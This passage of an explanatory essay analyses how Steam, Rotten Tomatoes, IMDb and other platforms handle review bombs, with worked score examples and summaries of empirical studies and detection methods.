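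The same rule now makes a review bomb more expensive for outsiders, who must each buy the game before they can affect its score. It does not stop existing owners. Most of the people who marked down *Helldivers 2* over the PlayStation account requirement already owned the game, and their reviews counted.

### Graphs instead of limits

In September 2017 Valve considered several ways to limit review bombs and rejected most of them. Total Gaming Network reproduced much of the company's reasoning. Removing the score would have forced shoppers to read the reviews and judge the complaints for themselves, but players had asked for a summary score and would still want one. Basing the score on much more recent reviews would have let it recover sooner, but every game's score would have fluctuated more and might have become less accurate.

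Valve also considered temporarily locking reviews, an idea modelled on the trading halts that stock exchanges impose when a share's price moves unusually. Valve reasoned that if a complaint mattered to future buyers, the score would still fall after the lock ended. It rejected the idea because a lock would have restricted players' ability to voice their opinions.

*Steam considers preventing review bombs, adds graphs instead* (Wawro, 2017) reports that Valve put a graph on every game's page showing positive and negative reviews over the game's lifetime. A shopper who sees a sudden block of negative reviews can click on it, read a sample from those days and decide whether the complaint matters. Users can still post reviews and the graph doesn't change the score, so it helps only shoppers who look at it. The graph also gives protesters a lasting record of their campaign, like the one on the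 *Helldivers 2* cape.

PC Gamer argued at the time that even with an automatic lock, Valve would be declaring a campaign illegitimate. Valve would then have to hire people to separate good reasons for a negative review from bad ones, which seemed out of character for a company that preferred automation. Eighteen months later, Valve assigned a team of its staff to do this.

### The 2019 rule on off-topic review bombs

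Valve announced the new rule in March 2019, in a statement reprinted in Shacknews' *Valve to remove off-topic review bombs from Steam scores*. Software monitors the reviews of every game on Steam, in as close to real time as possible, and flags abnormal activity without trying to determine the cause. A team at Valve then looks through reviews and community discussions to find the cause. If the team decides that the reviews are about something unrelated to whether future buyers will be happy with the game, it marks the start and end of the surge and notifies the developer. Valve then excludes all reviews posted in that period from the score, whatever their subject.

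The reviews stay on the page, and shoppers see a notice that the score excludes some of them. Users who disagree can change a setting to include off-topic surges in all the scores they see. Valve had tried the software on Steam's entire history and found many reasons for abnormal activity, with off-topic review bombs making up only a small part. It chose not to apply the rule to surges from before 2019.

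Valve excludes whole periods from a game's review score because its staff cannot read every review, so sincere reviews from those periods are excluded too. Suppose a game has 20,000 reviews, 90% of them positive. A protest adds 8,000 negative reviews, and during the same days 1,000 other players post sincere reviews of the game itself, half of them positive. If every review counts, the score falls to 63.8% (18,500 positive out of 29,000). Excluding only the protest reviews would bring it to 88.1% (18,500 out of 21,000), while excluding the whole period returns it to 90%.

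The lifetime score loses little accuracy this way, since 88.1% and 90% get the same label. The score for the last 30 days loses more. Suppose 1,500 of the original 20,000 reviews also fall within those 30 days, and 90% of those 1,500 are positive.

| Reviews counted | Lifetime score | Score for the last 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 63.8%, "Mixed" | 17.6%, "Overwhelmingly Negative" |
| All except the protest | 88.1%, "Very Positive" | 74.0%, "Mostly Positive" |
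| Only those outside the marked period | 90.0%, "Very Positive" | 90.0%, "Very Positive" |

The 1,000 sincere reviewers liked the game much less than earlier players did, perhaps because of a faulty update. Excluding the whole period hides this drop from shoppers, who would see it in the recent score if only the protest reviews were removed. Still, counting every review would mislead shoppers far more than the exclusion does, because a score of 17.6% implies that almost nobody likes the game.

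The rule had its first prominent test within weeks. In April 2019 the publisher 2K announced that *Borderlands 3* would at first be sold on PC only through the Epic Games Store, a rival of Steam. Angry Steam users posted negative reviews of earlier games in the series. PC Gamer's *Valve's anti-review bomb measures strip 4000+ negative reviews from Borderlands* reported around 4,000 excluded reviews. According to TweakTown, the marked period for *Borderlands 2* ran from 3 to 7 April. Gamereactor found that with the filter switched off, *Borderlands 2* dropped to "Mixed" and the recent score of another game in the series fell to "Mostly Negative".

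Valve appears to use the power sparingly. Chen and colleagues examined a public collection of Steam reviews for 315 popular games, running to January 2021, and found that some days were missing. *Rocket League*, for example, had no reviews for 1–9 May 2019, just after its studio's sale to Epic. They took such gaps as a sign of excluded periods and found only 15 missing days in almost two years, spread over three large games. The count may miss some exclusions, and it covers only a selection of popular games. Downloaded collections of reviews may also lack the surges that researchers want to study.

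Steamworks describes a review bomb as an abnormal change in both the volume and sentiment of reviews, so a campaign can probably avoid detection by posting slowly. Eight thousand negative reviews in a week would stand out for almost any game, but the same number spread over a year is about 22 a day, which a popular game could receive without a campaign. The slow campaign would do the same damage to the lifetime score, but it would be harder to organize because participants would have to keep going for months without a dramatic fall in the score to encourage them.

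### More reviews, and separate scores by language

In October 2019, Steam began asking players whether they wanted to review a game they had recently played. Valve wanted to hear from more people and did not present the change as a defence. Chen and colleagues cite Valve's figures, which show daily reviews roughly quadrupling, from about 17,000 to 70,000. Having more ordinary reviews dilutes a surge. If the game in the example had 80,000 reviews instead of 20,000, the 8,000 protest reviews would lower its score from 90% to 81.8%, and it would keep its "Very Positive" label. To some extent, the extra reviews also dilute complaints about real problems with a game.

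Steam may also ask players to update a negative review if they kept playing after posting it. Reviews from a protest that has ended are good candidates for this request, since many protesters like the game and keep playing.

Since August 2025, Steam has also calculated separate scores by language for games with more than 2,000 total reviews and at least 200 in that language. Shoppers see the score for their main language by default. Valve told PC Gamer and other outlets that people in different regions can have very different experiences of the same game, for example because of a poor translation or slow connections. PCGamesN's *Valve changes how Steam's user reviews work, seemingly to counter review bombing* suggested a second motive. Players, most of them Chinese, had recently marked down *Baldur's Gate 3* because *Black Myth: Wukong* had lost a game of the year award to *Astro Bot*. *Astro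 Bot* is not on Steam, so they chose a game by the studio whose head had announced the winner.

Separate scores for each language limit a protest in one language to that language's score, but they also make that score fall further. Suppose that 2,000 of a game's 20,000 reviews are in Chinese, that 90% are positive in every language, and that 8,000 protesters then post negative reviews in Chinese. A combined score would fall to 64.3% for everyone. With separate scores, English-speaking shoppers still see 90%, while Chinese-speaking shoppers see 18%. Both groups get a better guide than the combined score if the complaint is about the Chinese translation, but only English speakers do if it is about an awards ceremony.

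A score based on fewer reviews is also easier to move. Pushing the combined score below 70%, where the label changes to "Mixed", would take 5,715 negative reviews, but 58 would be enough in a language with just 200 reviews. Another weakness, PCGamesN pointed out, is that protesters could write in English to reach English-speaking shoppers.

### Who decides what is off-topic

Valve's test is whether future buyers will be happy if they buy the game. Applying it requires a judgement about which complaints matter to buyers, and Rock Paper Shotgun's *Valve to remove "off topic" review bombs from Steam user scores* called the definition as vague as it gets. Some cases are straightforward. Someone who buys *Borderlands 2* is no worse off because *Borderlands 3* will first appear in another shop. But people who bought *Helldivers 2* in countries without the PlayStation Network stood to lose access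 to the game, and Valve left the reviews about this in the score.

Valve said it had debated for a long time whether to exclude surges of reviews about DRM (copy protection) and about changes to the EULA, the licence agreement that players must accept. It decided both were off-topic, reasoning that the general Steam player doesn't care about them as much, so the score predicts satisfaction better without those reviews. It added that players who do care are often willing to read further before they buy, and can still find the reviews.

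Under Valve's ruling that complaints about DRM are off-topic, a protest like the one against *Spore* in 2008 would be off-topic, even though the game's copy protection limited every buyer to three computers. Valve's argument rests on the claim that most players care little about DRM, but its statement gave no figures to support this. Even if the claim is right on average, DRM that slows a game down or locks out a paying customer affects people who had never thought about it.

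Valve seems to take the opposite view in its guide for developers. It says customers may base a review on practices unrelated to the game. Reviews reflect how happy people are with the game, its value for money, the company's business practices and the community around it, and Valve says "this is all valid feedback". The ordinary meaning of "business practices" includes licence agreements.

The two positions are compatible because the guide covers individual reviews and the 2019 rule covers surges. According to Steamworks, when a moderator marks a single review as off-topic, Steam shows it less prominently but still counts it. Five thousand reviews complaining about DRM therefore all affect the score if they are posted over several years, but may not affect it at all if they are posted in one week.

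It is reasonable for platforms to treat campaign reviews differently from ordinary ones. Suppose that 3% of a game's buyers dislike its DRM enough to mark it down. If they review at the same rate as everyone else, they lower the score by about three points, which fairly reflects how common their complaint is. If a campaign brings thousands of them to the page in a week, they might make up 30% of all reviews, and the score then depends more on who turned up than on how buyers feel. Excluding their reviews from the score overcorrects, however, because it leaves those who joined the campaign with no influence instead of too much.

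Valve named end-user licence agreements as an off-topic subject for reviews in 2019, but it has not always acted on that ruling straight away. In spring 2025, a YouTube video with almost half a million views accused Take-Two, the owner of 2K, of using a new licence agreement to spy on *Borderlands* players, and a wave of negative reviews followed. PC Gamer's *Borderlands series briefly review bombed on Steam for extremely flimsy reasons* examined the agreement and found nothing exceptional in it. Yet Sportskeeda's *Why is Borderlands 2 getting review bombed on Steam?* reported that the game's recent reviews had fallen to "Overwhelmingly Negative" and that its overall label had also dropped, so the reviews were counting towards its score at that point. Staff may not have finished their investigation, or they may have thought that a fear of spyware affects a buyer's happiness in a way that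 ordinary legal terms do not.

Developers have more opportunity than reviewers to influence Valve's decision to exclude reviews. Valve tells developers when it marks a period, and according to the guide, they can contact Valve if they think they are being review bombed. A player who thinks Valve has misjudged a protest can comment or change a setting that restores the excluded reviews for that player alone. The shoppers whom protesters want to reach have never heard of the dispute and will probably never change the setting.

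Valve also earns a commission on the games it scores, which gives it a reason to prefer high scores. The *Borderlands* case is harder to explain by self-interest alone, because Valve removed the protesters' reviews from the score even though the protesters were punishing a publisher for taking its next game to Steam's competitor.

### Verified ratings on Rotten Tomatoes

Rotten Tomatoes checks whether raters bought a ticket instead of judging the topic of their reviews. It introduced this check in May 2019, a few months after the campaign against *Captain Marvel*. People who rate a film can say where they bought their ticket, and if their email address matches an account with the ticket seller, the site marks the rating as verified. At launch this worked only with Fandango, an online ticket seller. When Rotten Tomatoes can check purchases, its default audience score uses only verified ratings,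 but visitors can switch to a score that includes all ratings.

In February 2019, Rotten Tomatoes stopped accepting comments on films before their release and replaced the "want to see" percentage with a plain count. Opponents could lower the percentage by voting against a film, but they cannot lower the count.

Verification makes each hostile rating cost the price of a ticket. Under the site's current rules, a film keeps its full popcorn bucket if at least 60% of raters give it 3.5 stars or more. If a film had 2,500 verified ratings, 99% of them positive, opponents would need 1,626 negative ones to bring it below 60%. At $12 a ticket, that would cost them nearly $20,000, while the same ratings in an unverified score would take time but no money. The cost deters a scattered crowd more than it deters a wealthy sponsor who wants to raise a score and can buy tickets in bulk.

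After the documentary *Melania* was released in January 2026, some people claimed that its Rotten Tomatoes audience score was rigged. The film's page on the site shows approval from 9% of 64 critics and 99% of more than 2,500 verified raters. CinemaBlend's *Rotten Tomatoes Speaks Out After Claims The Melania Doc's Score Was Rigged* reported that the audience figure fell a long way when unverified ratings were included. Rotten Tomatoes replied that no bots had manipulated the score and that the raters had bought tickets. The A.V. Club's *Rotten Tomatoes swears all its Melania audience reviews are real* noted allegations that someone had bought blocks of tickets and given them away, but said nobody had produced hard evidence.

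Differences between the groups of people rating the film could explain the gap between the scores, even without bots or other fraud. People who pay to see a film about Melania Trump are likely to admire her already, while those who rate it without a ticket include many who would never go. Proof of purchase shows that someone paid, which helps keep out strangers, but a ticket buyer may not have watched the film and may not resemble the next person thinking of going.

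Ticket verification also covers only part of the catalogue. Rotten Tomatoes says it shows the score from all raters where it cannot check for tickets, so a series that appears only on a streaming service may have no more protection than films had before 2019.

### IMDb's weighted average

IMDb accepts every vote but doesn't give every vote the same influence. Its published rating is a weighted average, in which each vote v has a weight w:

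(w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ).

If all the weights are equal, the weighted mean is the ordinary mean. If a suspicious vote has a weight of 0.1, ten such votes count as much as one normal vote. IMDb says that it may change the weighting when it detects unusual voting. An employee explained on the company's forum that the public breakdown still shows all votes unaltered and that the countermeasures apply only to the weighted rating.

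IMDb gave the 2023 remake of *The Little Mermaid* a weighted rating of 7.0 out of 10, compared with an unweighted mean of 4.7, and posted a notice about unusual activity. Baker-Whitelaw linked the low votes to a racist backlash against the film's lead actress, Halle Bailey. If every hostile voter gave the film 1 and everyone else averaged 7.0, the hostile share p satisfies 7(1 − p) + p = 4.7, so p is about 38% of all votes. This rough estimate depends on IMDb's weighted rating matching the other voters' average.

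Outsiders cannot check that guess, because IMDb keeps its weights secret. A film-maker who posted on the forum as VaDirector tried to reproduce a rating of 4.1. VaDirector left out every vote of 8, 9 or 10 and kept every 1, but still got a higher figure. IMDb may have had good grounds for discounting those votes, but the film-maker had no way to find out. VaDirector also argued that people would avoid whatever IMDb penalizes if they knew what it was. That might be true of honest film-makers, but publishing the rules would also help cheaters get around them, which is the usual reason for keeping such rules secret.

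Weighting can still count sincere votes cast during a surge, if the site can identify them, whereas Steam excludes all reviews from the affected dates. Steam's method is cruder but easier to check, because a shopper can see which dates Valve excluded, read the reviews and restore them to the score.

### Yelp, Google and Apple

Yelp uses a lock similar to the one Valve rejected. When a business is in the news and gets a surge of reviews, Yelp puts an alert on its page, as it did for the Red Hen in 2018, and may temporarily stop accepting new reviews. Moderators then remove reviews that seem to be prompted by the news rather than a visit. Because Yelp requires reviews to reflect first-hand experience, it can remove both praise and abuse from people who never visited without taking a side in the dispute.

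Pausing reviews does less harm to a restaurant's customers than to a game's players. A small restaurant may receive a handful of genuine reviews in a week, and those diners can post later, whereas a popular game may receive thousands. Yelp usually has no receipt to check, so moderators must infer from the text whether someone ate there. A protester who invents a complaint about cold soup is harder to catch than one who writes about politics.

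Google's app store relies on deleting reviews that Google judges to break its rules, which also removes their effect on the rating. The public cannot see the deleted reviews, so outsiders have no way to assess Google's removal of TikTok ratings or its opposite decisions about Robinhood.

On Apple's store, developers can report a review they believe breaks the rules, but Apple decides whether to remove it. Apple also lets developers reset their ratings, which discards honest ratings too, much as Steam's exclusions do. Unlike with Steam's exclusions, the company that received the bad ratings decides whether to reset them, and it does not have to show that there was a campaign.

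### What the law forbids

American and British law on fake reviews targets deception, mostly by businesses. The British counterpart of the FTC's rule, the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, bans traders from submitting or commissioning reviews that falsely claim to reflect someone's genuine experience. It also requires businesses that publish reviews to take reasonable steps to prevent and remove fakes.

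Neither law bans customers from agreeing to post honest negative reviews on the same day. An organizer deceives nobody by asking real owners of a game to say what they think of its new licence agreement. Both laws apply if a rival company organizes the campaign and pays people to pose as owners. Other laws, such as those on defamation and harassment, can still apply to what individual protesters write.

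Platforms may set stricter rules than the law, and some are stricter than others. Steam's rules for reviewers forbid using several accounts, pressuring other players and payment for reviews, but they do not forbid joining a protest. A customer who takes part in an off-topic review bomb may therefore have followed both the law and these rules and still have no effect on the default score.

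## What large collections of reviews show about campaigns

Any filter for campaign ratings relies on an assumption about who posts them. If they come mostly from new accounts pasting the same text, a platform can filter them out without affecting its regular users, but that filter will miss most of them if regular users are the ones posting. Researchers have tested this assumption on large collections of reviews and found that who posts campaign ratings depends largely on whom a site allows to post.

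### *The Last of Us Part II* on Metacritic

Sony released *The Last of Us Part II*, a horror-themed game, on 19 June 2020. Trailers had already angered some players, who objected to its LGBTQ romance and its two female leads, one of them heavily muscled. Anyone with a Metacritic account can score a game from 0 to 10, and within days this game had more reviews than anything else on the site. Its average user score started below 5 and settled at about 5.7 after 40 days, compared with a typical score of 7.

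Cantone and colleagues downloaded 65,466 written reviews on 1 August 2020 and analysed the 51,120 that were in English. About 37% of these gave the game 0 or 1, 33% gave it 10, and the remaining 30% gave it a score from 2 to 9.

Low scores dominated the first four to six days, when reviews came fastest, and high scores prevailed in the following weeks. Some of the 10s were counter-bombing, from people who wrote that the game did not deserve the score and that they wanted to offset the zeros. Based on the published counts, the 10s raised the mean of the English reviews from 2.5 to 5.0, although many presumably came from fans who would have given a 10 anyway. A filter that discarded every 0, 1 and 10 would have changed the mean only slightly, to 5.4, because the high and low scores nearly cancelled out.

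To find out what the reviewers cared about, the researchers searched the reviews for words from four lists. A review could match more than one list. One list, with words such as "bombing", "hater" and "critic", was meant to catch "meta-opinions", the researchers' term for opinions about other people's opinions.

| Theme | Reviews | Mean score | Gave 10 | Gave 0 or 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 7,126 | 3.05 | 15% | 55% |
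| LGBTQ people and relationships | 5,039 | 4.20 | 24% | 43% |
| Other reviewers and critics | 20,060 | 5.93 | 39% | 27% |
| Technical and artistic features | 36,547 | 5.06 | 30% | 34% |

Reviews about other reviewers were the only group in which 10s outnumbered 0s and 1s. Cantone and colleagues conclude that anger at the bombers was the main cause of the counter-bombing and produced more reviews than political or anti-gay feeling did among the bombers. But the word lists are crude. The list for reviews about other reviewers includes the fragment "scor", which also matches praise for the game's musical score, so the count of 20,060 is probably too high. The reviewers who openly said they were correcting the average are better evidence, but nobody counted them.

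The last row of the table suggests that protest is hard to separate from criticism by topic. Almost two-thirds of the reviews that mentioned features such as graphics, combat or story still gave an extreme score. Some of these reviewers may have cared mainly about the game itself, while others may have complained about the plot because that looks more respectable than complaining about lesbians.

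When the researchers checked the accounts again in January 2021, 79% had reviewed nothing else on Metacritic, which can be a sign of sock puppets. These one-time accounts were common on both sides, making up 80% of those that gave a 0 and 84% of those that gave a 10. They also gave a slightly higher average score than the experienced accounts, 5.15 against 4.63. If the attackers had relied more heavily on sock puppets, one would expect a lower average from the one-time accounts. Fewer than 4% of the reviews showed obvious signs of fakery, though Metacritic may have deleted some fakes before the download.

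Later reviews defending the game may have been less genuine than those attacking it. The share of experienced reviewers fell over time only among people who gave a 10. This could be because newcomers had heard about the dispute, or because sock puppet accounts were praising the game.

Evidence from one game cannot show that every review bomb provokes a counter-bombing, and the researchers do not claim that it does. The game's defenders were responding to reviews and a score they could read, but a chatbot's thumbs buttons do not show users other people's feedback.

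### Marked periods on Steam

The largest study is *Defusing the Bomb* (Ribeiro, 2026), a master's dissertation at the Federal University of Viçosa in Brazil. Ribeiro listed 157,825 games on Steam and collected more than 103 million reviews of the 83,420 that had any. Valve had marked an off-topic period on 118 of those games. Ribeiro read the reviews from each period and kept 89 games, with one episode each.

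The 29 rejected games show how imperfect Valve's labels are. In 16 of them, most of the marked reviews were positive and often seemed to be paid for or encouraged by rewards. Another seven had no clear off-topic complaint. Players of *Tools Up!*, for example, were mostly unhappy that it lacked a multiplayer mode. Four had marked periods lasting more than three years, which were probably mistakes. The last two had too few reviews to study. One of these, *Chicken Bomb*, had six reviews in total.

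The dissertation's abstract reports 11,800,720 review-bombing reviews, but that is the total number of reviews for the 89 games. Only 292,916 of them, or 2.5%, date from the marked periods. Even that figure overstates the number of protests, because 124,703 of those reviews, or 43%, recommended the game. Ribeiro used software to sort reviews by theme, and it could classify about half of the positive ones. About 91% of those were about how fun the game was, how it played or, in one popular series, driving trucks.

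Valve's practice of excluding whole periods from the score has probably removed tens of thousands of ordinary reviews. A thumbs-up does not always mean approval. When an update to *Total War: Rome II* made female generals more common, some players recommended the game but attacked the change in the text of their reviews. Ribeiro suspects they chose a positive rating to avoid detection, but offers no direct evidence of their motives.

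The study treats Steam's labels as correct, so it covers only the surges that Valve judged off-topic. The largest of these 89 is a 2023 protest against *War Thunder*, which brought in about 100,000 reviews over 44 days. *Helldivers 2* drew more than twice as many negative reviews within days but is not included, because Valve left those reviews in the score. The *War Thunder* protest was about in-game prices, which seem to matter to future players at least as much as the account requirement that prompted the *Helldivers 2* reviews.

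Valve would not normally call complaints about a broken new game off-topic, so its labels would leave out most launch protests. This weakens Ribeiro's inference that review bombs are seldom about faults at launch, which is based on the finding that 87.6% of the episodes came more than a year after the game's release. The yearly totals are easier to interpret. They rose from 11 episodes in 2021 to 38 in 2022, when several developers took public positions on Russia's invasion of Ukraine and some players punished them for it.

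Reviewers tended to write like cheated customers, whatever the dispute was about. About 75% of the negative reviews that the software could sort were accusations of fraud or demands for refunds, and 87 of the 89 games received such reviews. One Russian-speaking player of *Euro Truck Simulator 2* told the developer to stay out of politics and regretted that a refund was not possible. A filter for political words would miss many reviews of this kind, and a filter for refund demands would also catch people with faulty games.

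### Who takes part

Ribeiro identified 260,439 people who had posted during a marked period and compared them with 7.1 million who had reviewed the same games only at other times. The first group had played for a median of about 125 hours when they wrote their reviews, compared with about 100 hours for the second. The first group had also reviewed fewer games, a median of five compared with seven, and recommended a smaller share of them. Reviews from the two groups were about the same length. Only about 10% of the first group had posted in more than one marked period, and 1.38% in more than two.

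Ribeiro concludes that established and highly engaged users drive review bombs. The figures support "established" and rule out large numbers of throwaway accounts. The evidence for "highly engaged" is weaker. The group includes everyone who posted on the marked dates, so its medians reflect people who recommended the game as well as protesters. Playing time also grows with a game's age, and most of these episodes hit games that were more than a year old. A better test would compare people who posted negative reviews during a marked period with those who did so for the same game a month earlier.

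On Metacritic, by contrast, four out of five reviewers had never reviewed anything else. Most of this difference probably comes from the sites' rules. A person can join Metacritic and score a game within minutes without having played it. According to Steamworks, Steam accepts reviews only from people with recorded playtime, though playtime from a free weekend or a borrowed copy counts. This rule keeps out most people who don't already play the game.

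The two studies also measured different kinds of experience: Cantone and colleagues counted reviews, while Ribeiro also counted hours of play. Someone who had finished *The Last of Us Part II* twice and then joined Metacritic to defend it would count as a newcomer there but as an experienced player on Steam. The results are therefore compatible, and on both sites most participants seem to have been real people who joined in for one dispute.

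If an AI company counts thumbs ratings from any free account, a campaign could look like the one on Metacritic. If it counts only long-standing customers, the campaigners who remain will look like everyone else, and the company will not be able to identify them by account age.

### Detecting a surge from text and timing

Coronado-Blázquez (2024), in *A NLP Approach to "Review Bombing" in Metacritic PC Videogames User Ratings*, tried to recognize review bombs from their wording. The study covered PC games that critics had scored at least four points higher, out of ten, than users had, which gave 68 games with 52,863 reviews in English. It counted any review with a score of 1 or less as bombing and trained a program to find the words that distinguished those reviews from the rest.

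The program classified 88% of the test reviews correctly. It missed 27% of the bombing reviews and wrongly flagged 4% of the others. These figures imply that about 35% of the test reviews counted as bombing, so a program that never flagged anything would have been right about 65% of the time.

The bigger problem is that nobody checked whether there had been a campaign before assigning the labels. The program learned to tell from a review's words whether its score was very low, which is easier than detecting a campaign. If critics enjoyed a game that later crashed on many players' computers, thousands of sincere, uncoordinated complaints would count as a review bomb. The vocabulary also depends on the games chosen. The most predictive words were about companies, money, disappointment and bad remakes of old games, and political terms hardly mattered. Coronado-Blázquez points out that the campaigns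 best known for political terms, including the one against *The Last of Us Part II*, were about PlayStation games, which were not in the data. A detector trained on these 68 games might therefore have struggled with the most famous case on the same website.

Ribeiro tried to detect bombed periods rather than individual reviews. He divided each game's history into 30-day windows and counted a window as bombed if it overlapped a period marked by Valve by even one day. This gave 148 bombed windows and 8,661 ordinary ones. A language model turned each review into a list of 384 numbers representing its meaning, and Ribeiro averaged these over each window. The detector's inputs were these averages and ten other measures, such as the share of negative reviews and how many reviews were near-copies of one another.

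Three of the ten measures influenced the detector most:

- how far the window's reviews were in meaning from the game's reviews as a whole
- the share of reviews that were negative
- how much the reviews differed in meaning from those in the previous window.

The size of the surge, measured as the share of the game's reviews that fell within the window, ranked only eighth out of ten in importance. A review bomb was easiest to recognize when reviewers suddenly changed the subject and turned negative at the same time. This finding is useful because Valve's software starts by looking for unusual activity.

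Two figures describe how well such a detector works. Precision is the share of its alarms that are right, and recall is the share of real cases that it finds. The F1 score combines them as

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

and is high only if both are high. In its best version, Ribeiro's detector had a precision of 0.68 and a recall of 0.69. Its F1 score, averaged over five rounds of testing, was 0.678, which the dissertation gives as 0.67. Coronado-Blázquez reports an F1 score of 0.86, but that is an average over bombing and ordinary reviews, and ordinary ones are easier to get right. Averaged in the same way, Ribeiro's detector scores 0.83.

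The F1 score of 0.67 overstates the detector's performance in one respect. Before testing, Ribeiro removed every window in which fewer than 10% of the reviews were negative, including 15 of the 148 bombed windows. If those 15 count as misses, recall falls from 69% to about 62%.

False alarms would be a bigger problem in practice. The detector wrongly flagged about 1.1% of ordinary windows. That was tolerable in a test with 35 ordinary windows for each bombed one, but bombed windows are far rarer on Steam as a whole. At the same rate, a million ordinary windows would produce about 11,000 false alarms for someone to check. The detector also compares each window with later reviews, so in its present form it can identify review bombs only after they happen.

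Ribeiro also tried using only the meaning of each review, one review at a time, and the best F1 score was 0.17. The gap is partly due to a harder task, since a single review from a marked period may be ordinary praise. The result still suggests that reading reviews one by one is a poor way to find a campaign. An AI company that examined each thumbs-down separately would probably have the same trouble, because one angry rating looks much the same whether or not it is part of a campaign.

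### Detecting accounts that come back

Paid reviewers are easier to trace than protesters in one way, because they return for the next job. *Smoke Screener or Straight Shooter* (Zheng, Xue and colleagues, 2017) studied paid reviewers on Dianping, a Chinese review site for restaurants, hotels and other local businesses. The data covered 10.5 million reviews from January 2014 to June 2015.

The researchers posed as recruits to learn how the trade worked. Businesses that wanted better ratings paid an agent, and team leaders assigned the jobs to workers. A leader either wrote the review or approved the worker's draft and posting time, and paid only if the review was still online three to seven days later. Accounts with Dianping's lowest user rating earned $0.30 a review, while those with the highest earned $5.98, because the site was less likely to delete reviews from highly rated accounts and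 more likely to display them prominently. Some of the highly rated accounts belonged to real diners who usually posted honest reviews and occasionally took a paid job.

Zheng and colleagues looked for accounts that took part in rating campaigns. They first grouped accounts that reviewed the same businesses, then identified the dates on which each group seemed to be running a campaign, and then ranked accounts by how heavily they took part. Heavy participation is suspicious because an honest diner may happen to visit a restaurant during one campaign but is unlikely to do so during ten.

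The method found more than 108,100 fake reviews, about 1% of the total, from some 34,000 accounts. Dianping's own filter had caught fewer than 34% of these reviews. When the researchers inspected the 1,000 most suspicious accounts by hand, they judged 93.8% to be paid reviewers of the more sophisticated kind. This suggests the method is precise, although the researchers judging the accounts had also designed it. Its recall is unknown because nobody has a full list of Dianping's fake reviews.

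About 30% of cinemas had taken part in a campaign to buy praise, compared with 5.5% of restaurants. Some of the groups also worked for chain stores, a finding that Zheng and colleagues contrast with earlier research on Yelp.

A method published in September 2026 also relies on returning accounts, but ignores what they write. In *Principled Detection of Coordinated Manipulation from Aggregate Distortion and Account Reuse*, Guo, Hu and Zhang (2026) first compare the ratings an item received in some period with the item's usual pattern, without considering who gave them. They measure the difference as the average number of stars by which ratings would have to move to turn one pattern into the other, then subtract the difference that chance alone would produce.

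Suppose a kettle's ratings are usually 60% five stars and 40% one star, but 80% of a new batch of 30 are five stars. To restore the usual pattern, a fifth of the ratings would have to move by four stars, an average of 0.8 stars per rating. Chance would produce an average difference of about 0.28 in a batch of that size, which leaves 0.52 as evidence that something is unusual.

Only then does the method look at accounts. If d is the evidence from period t, and a is the number of ratings that account u gave in that period, the account's total is

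S(u) = a(u,1)d(1) + a(u,2)d(2) + … + a(u,T)d(T).

A single appearance in an unusual batch of reviews is weak evidence against an account, because honest buyers post in those batches too, but an account that appears in many of them builds up a high total.

Guo and colleagues tested this on old Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products. They took a batch of 30 ratings, changed six of them to five stars, and assigned those six to invented accounts. Across the tests, they varied only how many of the six each account had posted. The table gives the chance that a randomly chosen invented account ranks above a randomly chosen real one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

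| Ratings posted by each invented account | Ranked by the new method | Ranked by number of ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.498 |
| 2 | 0.562 | 0.998 |
| 4 | 0.626 | 1.000 |
| 8 | 0.706 | 1.000 |
| 16 | 0.797 | 1.000 |

Counting each account's ratings worked much better than Guo and colleagues' new method, because few real accounts had reviewed more than one of the sampled products. In a search through about 1.68 million real accounts, investigators would have had to inspect 907 accounts to find half of the invented ones by counting, and 5,144 with the new method. The new method does better when cheats are no more active than everyone else. When Guo and colleagues matched each invented account with an honest one that had exactly the same activity, counting was useless, but their method still scored 0.744.

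The first row matters most for review bombs. If every account posts only once, the method cannot single out anyone, and its designers say that one-off attacks are outside its scope. On Steam, about 90% of the people who posted during a marked period did so in only one such period, and most of the Metacritic accounts never reviewed anything else. The techniques that work best against hired reviewers are therefore of little use against a crowd of customers who protest once. They might still detect that a crowd had distorted the ratings, but they could not identify the accounts involved.

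### Reviews written by AI

Cantone and colleagues warn that language models can produce fake reviews that even the best detectors miss, though they cite earlier research for this and did not test it themselves. None of the detectors above has been tested on a campaign known to use AI-written reviews, so no one has measured how much accuracy they have lost.

Some methods of detecting fake reviews have almost certainly become weaker. Cantone and colleagues looked for signs such as copied text, repeated words and strings like "aaaaaah", which people type to reach Metacritic's 75-character minimum. A language model can write a thousand different reviews that are long enough, so a cheat no longer needs to copy text or add filler. Ribeiro's detector might hold up better, because a thousand reviews about the same grievance would still change the mix of topics, however well written they were. An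 organizer could get around that by asking for complaints about graphics, bugs and controls in the proportions that the game usually receives.

The Dianping study suggests that AI-written reviews are less of a change than they seem. Team leaders were already supplying polished, varied reviews in 2014, and most got past the filter. AI makes such reviews easier to produce, which matters most to people who want a great many of them. It doesn't hide a sudden shift in scores or an account that appears in repeated campaigns, and it can't give a new Steam account a play history of 125 hours. Buttons for rating a chatbot's answers often collect no text, so companies that rely on them have to look for campaigns in timing, scores and account histories anyway.

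Players complain less often about AI-written reviews than about review bombs. Carless (2026), in *Will fewer people buy your Steam game due to player reviews?*, asked about 3,800 keen Steam players what they found least helpful in Steam reviews. Of those who gave a usable answer, 11% mentioned review bombing and similar disputes, and 6% mentioned fake, paid or AI-generated reviews. The second figure doesn't capture fakes that players failed to notice.

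### Effects on sales

Review bombers often hope to cost a company money, but Valve says in its guide for developers that it has not seen "a correlation between review bombs and purchasing behavior". Although Valve has better sales data than anyone else, the guide gives no figures and does not explain how the company looked for a correlation. The statement also appears in a passage meant to reassure developers whose games are under attack.

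Outside research has mostly examined the broader question of whether games with better reviews sell more. In *The Signaling Effect of Critics*, Cox and Kaimann (2013) studied 1,480 games and their sales between 2004 and 2010. Critics' reviews had a significant effect on sales, substantially larger than that of players' reviews. That would fit Valve's statement, but the data end before Steam introduced user reviews in 2013 and began to show shoppers a score beside each game.

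Krämer, Weiger and Heidenreich returned to the question in *Do all stars shine the same?* (*Journal of Business Research*, 2025), allowing that an extra point might matter more at some scores than at others. Startup Daily's *Everyone's a critic* (2025) described what appears to be the same study and reported that sales were linked more closely to critics' reviews than to players' reviews. Even if the link is weak across many games, a score that collapses over a weekend could still affect an individual game's sales.

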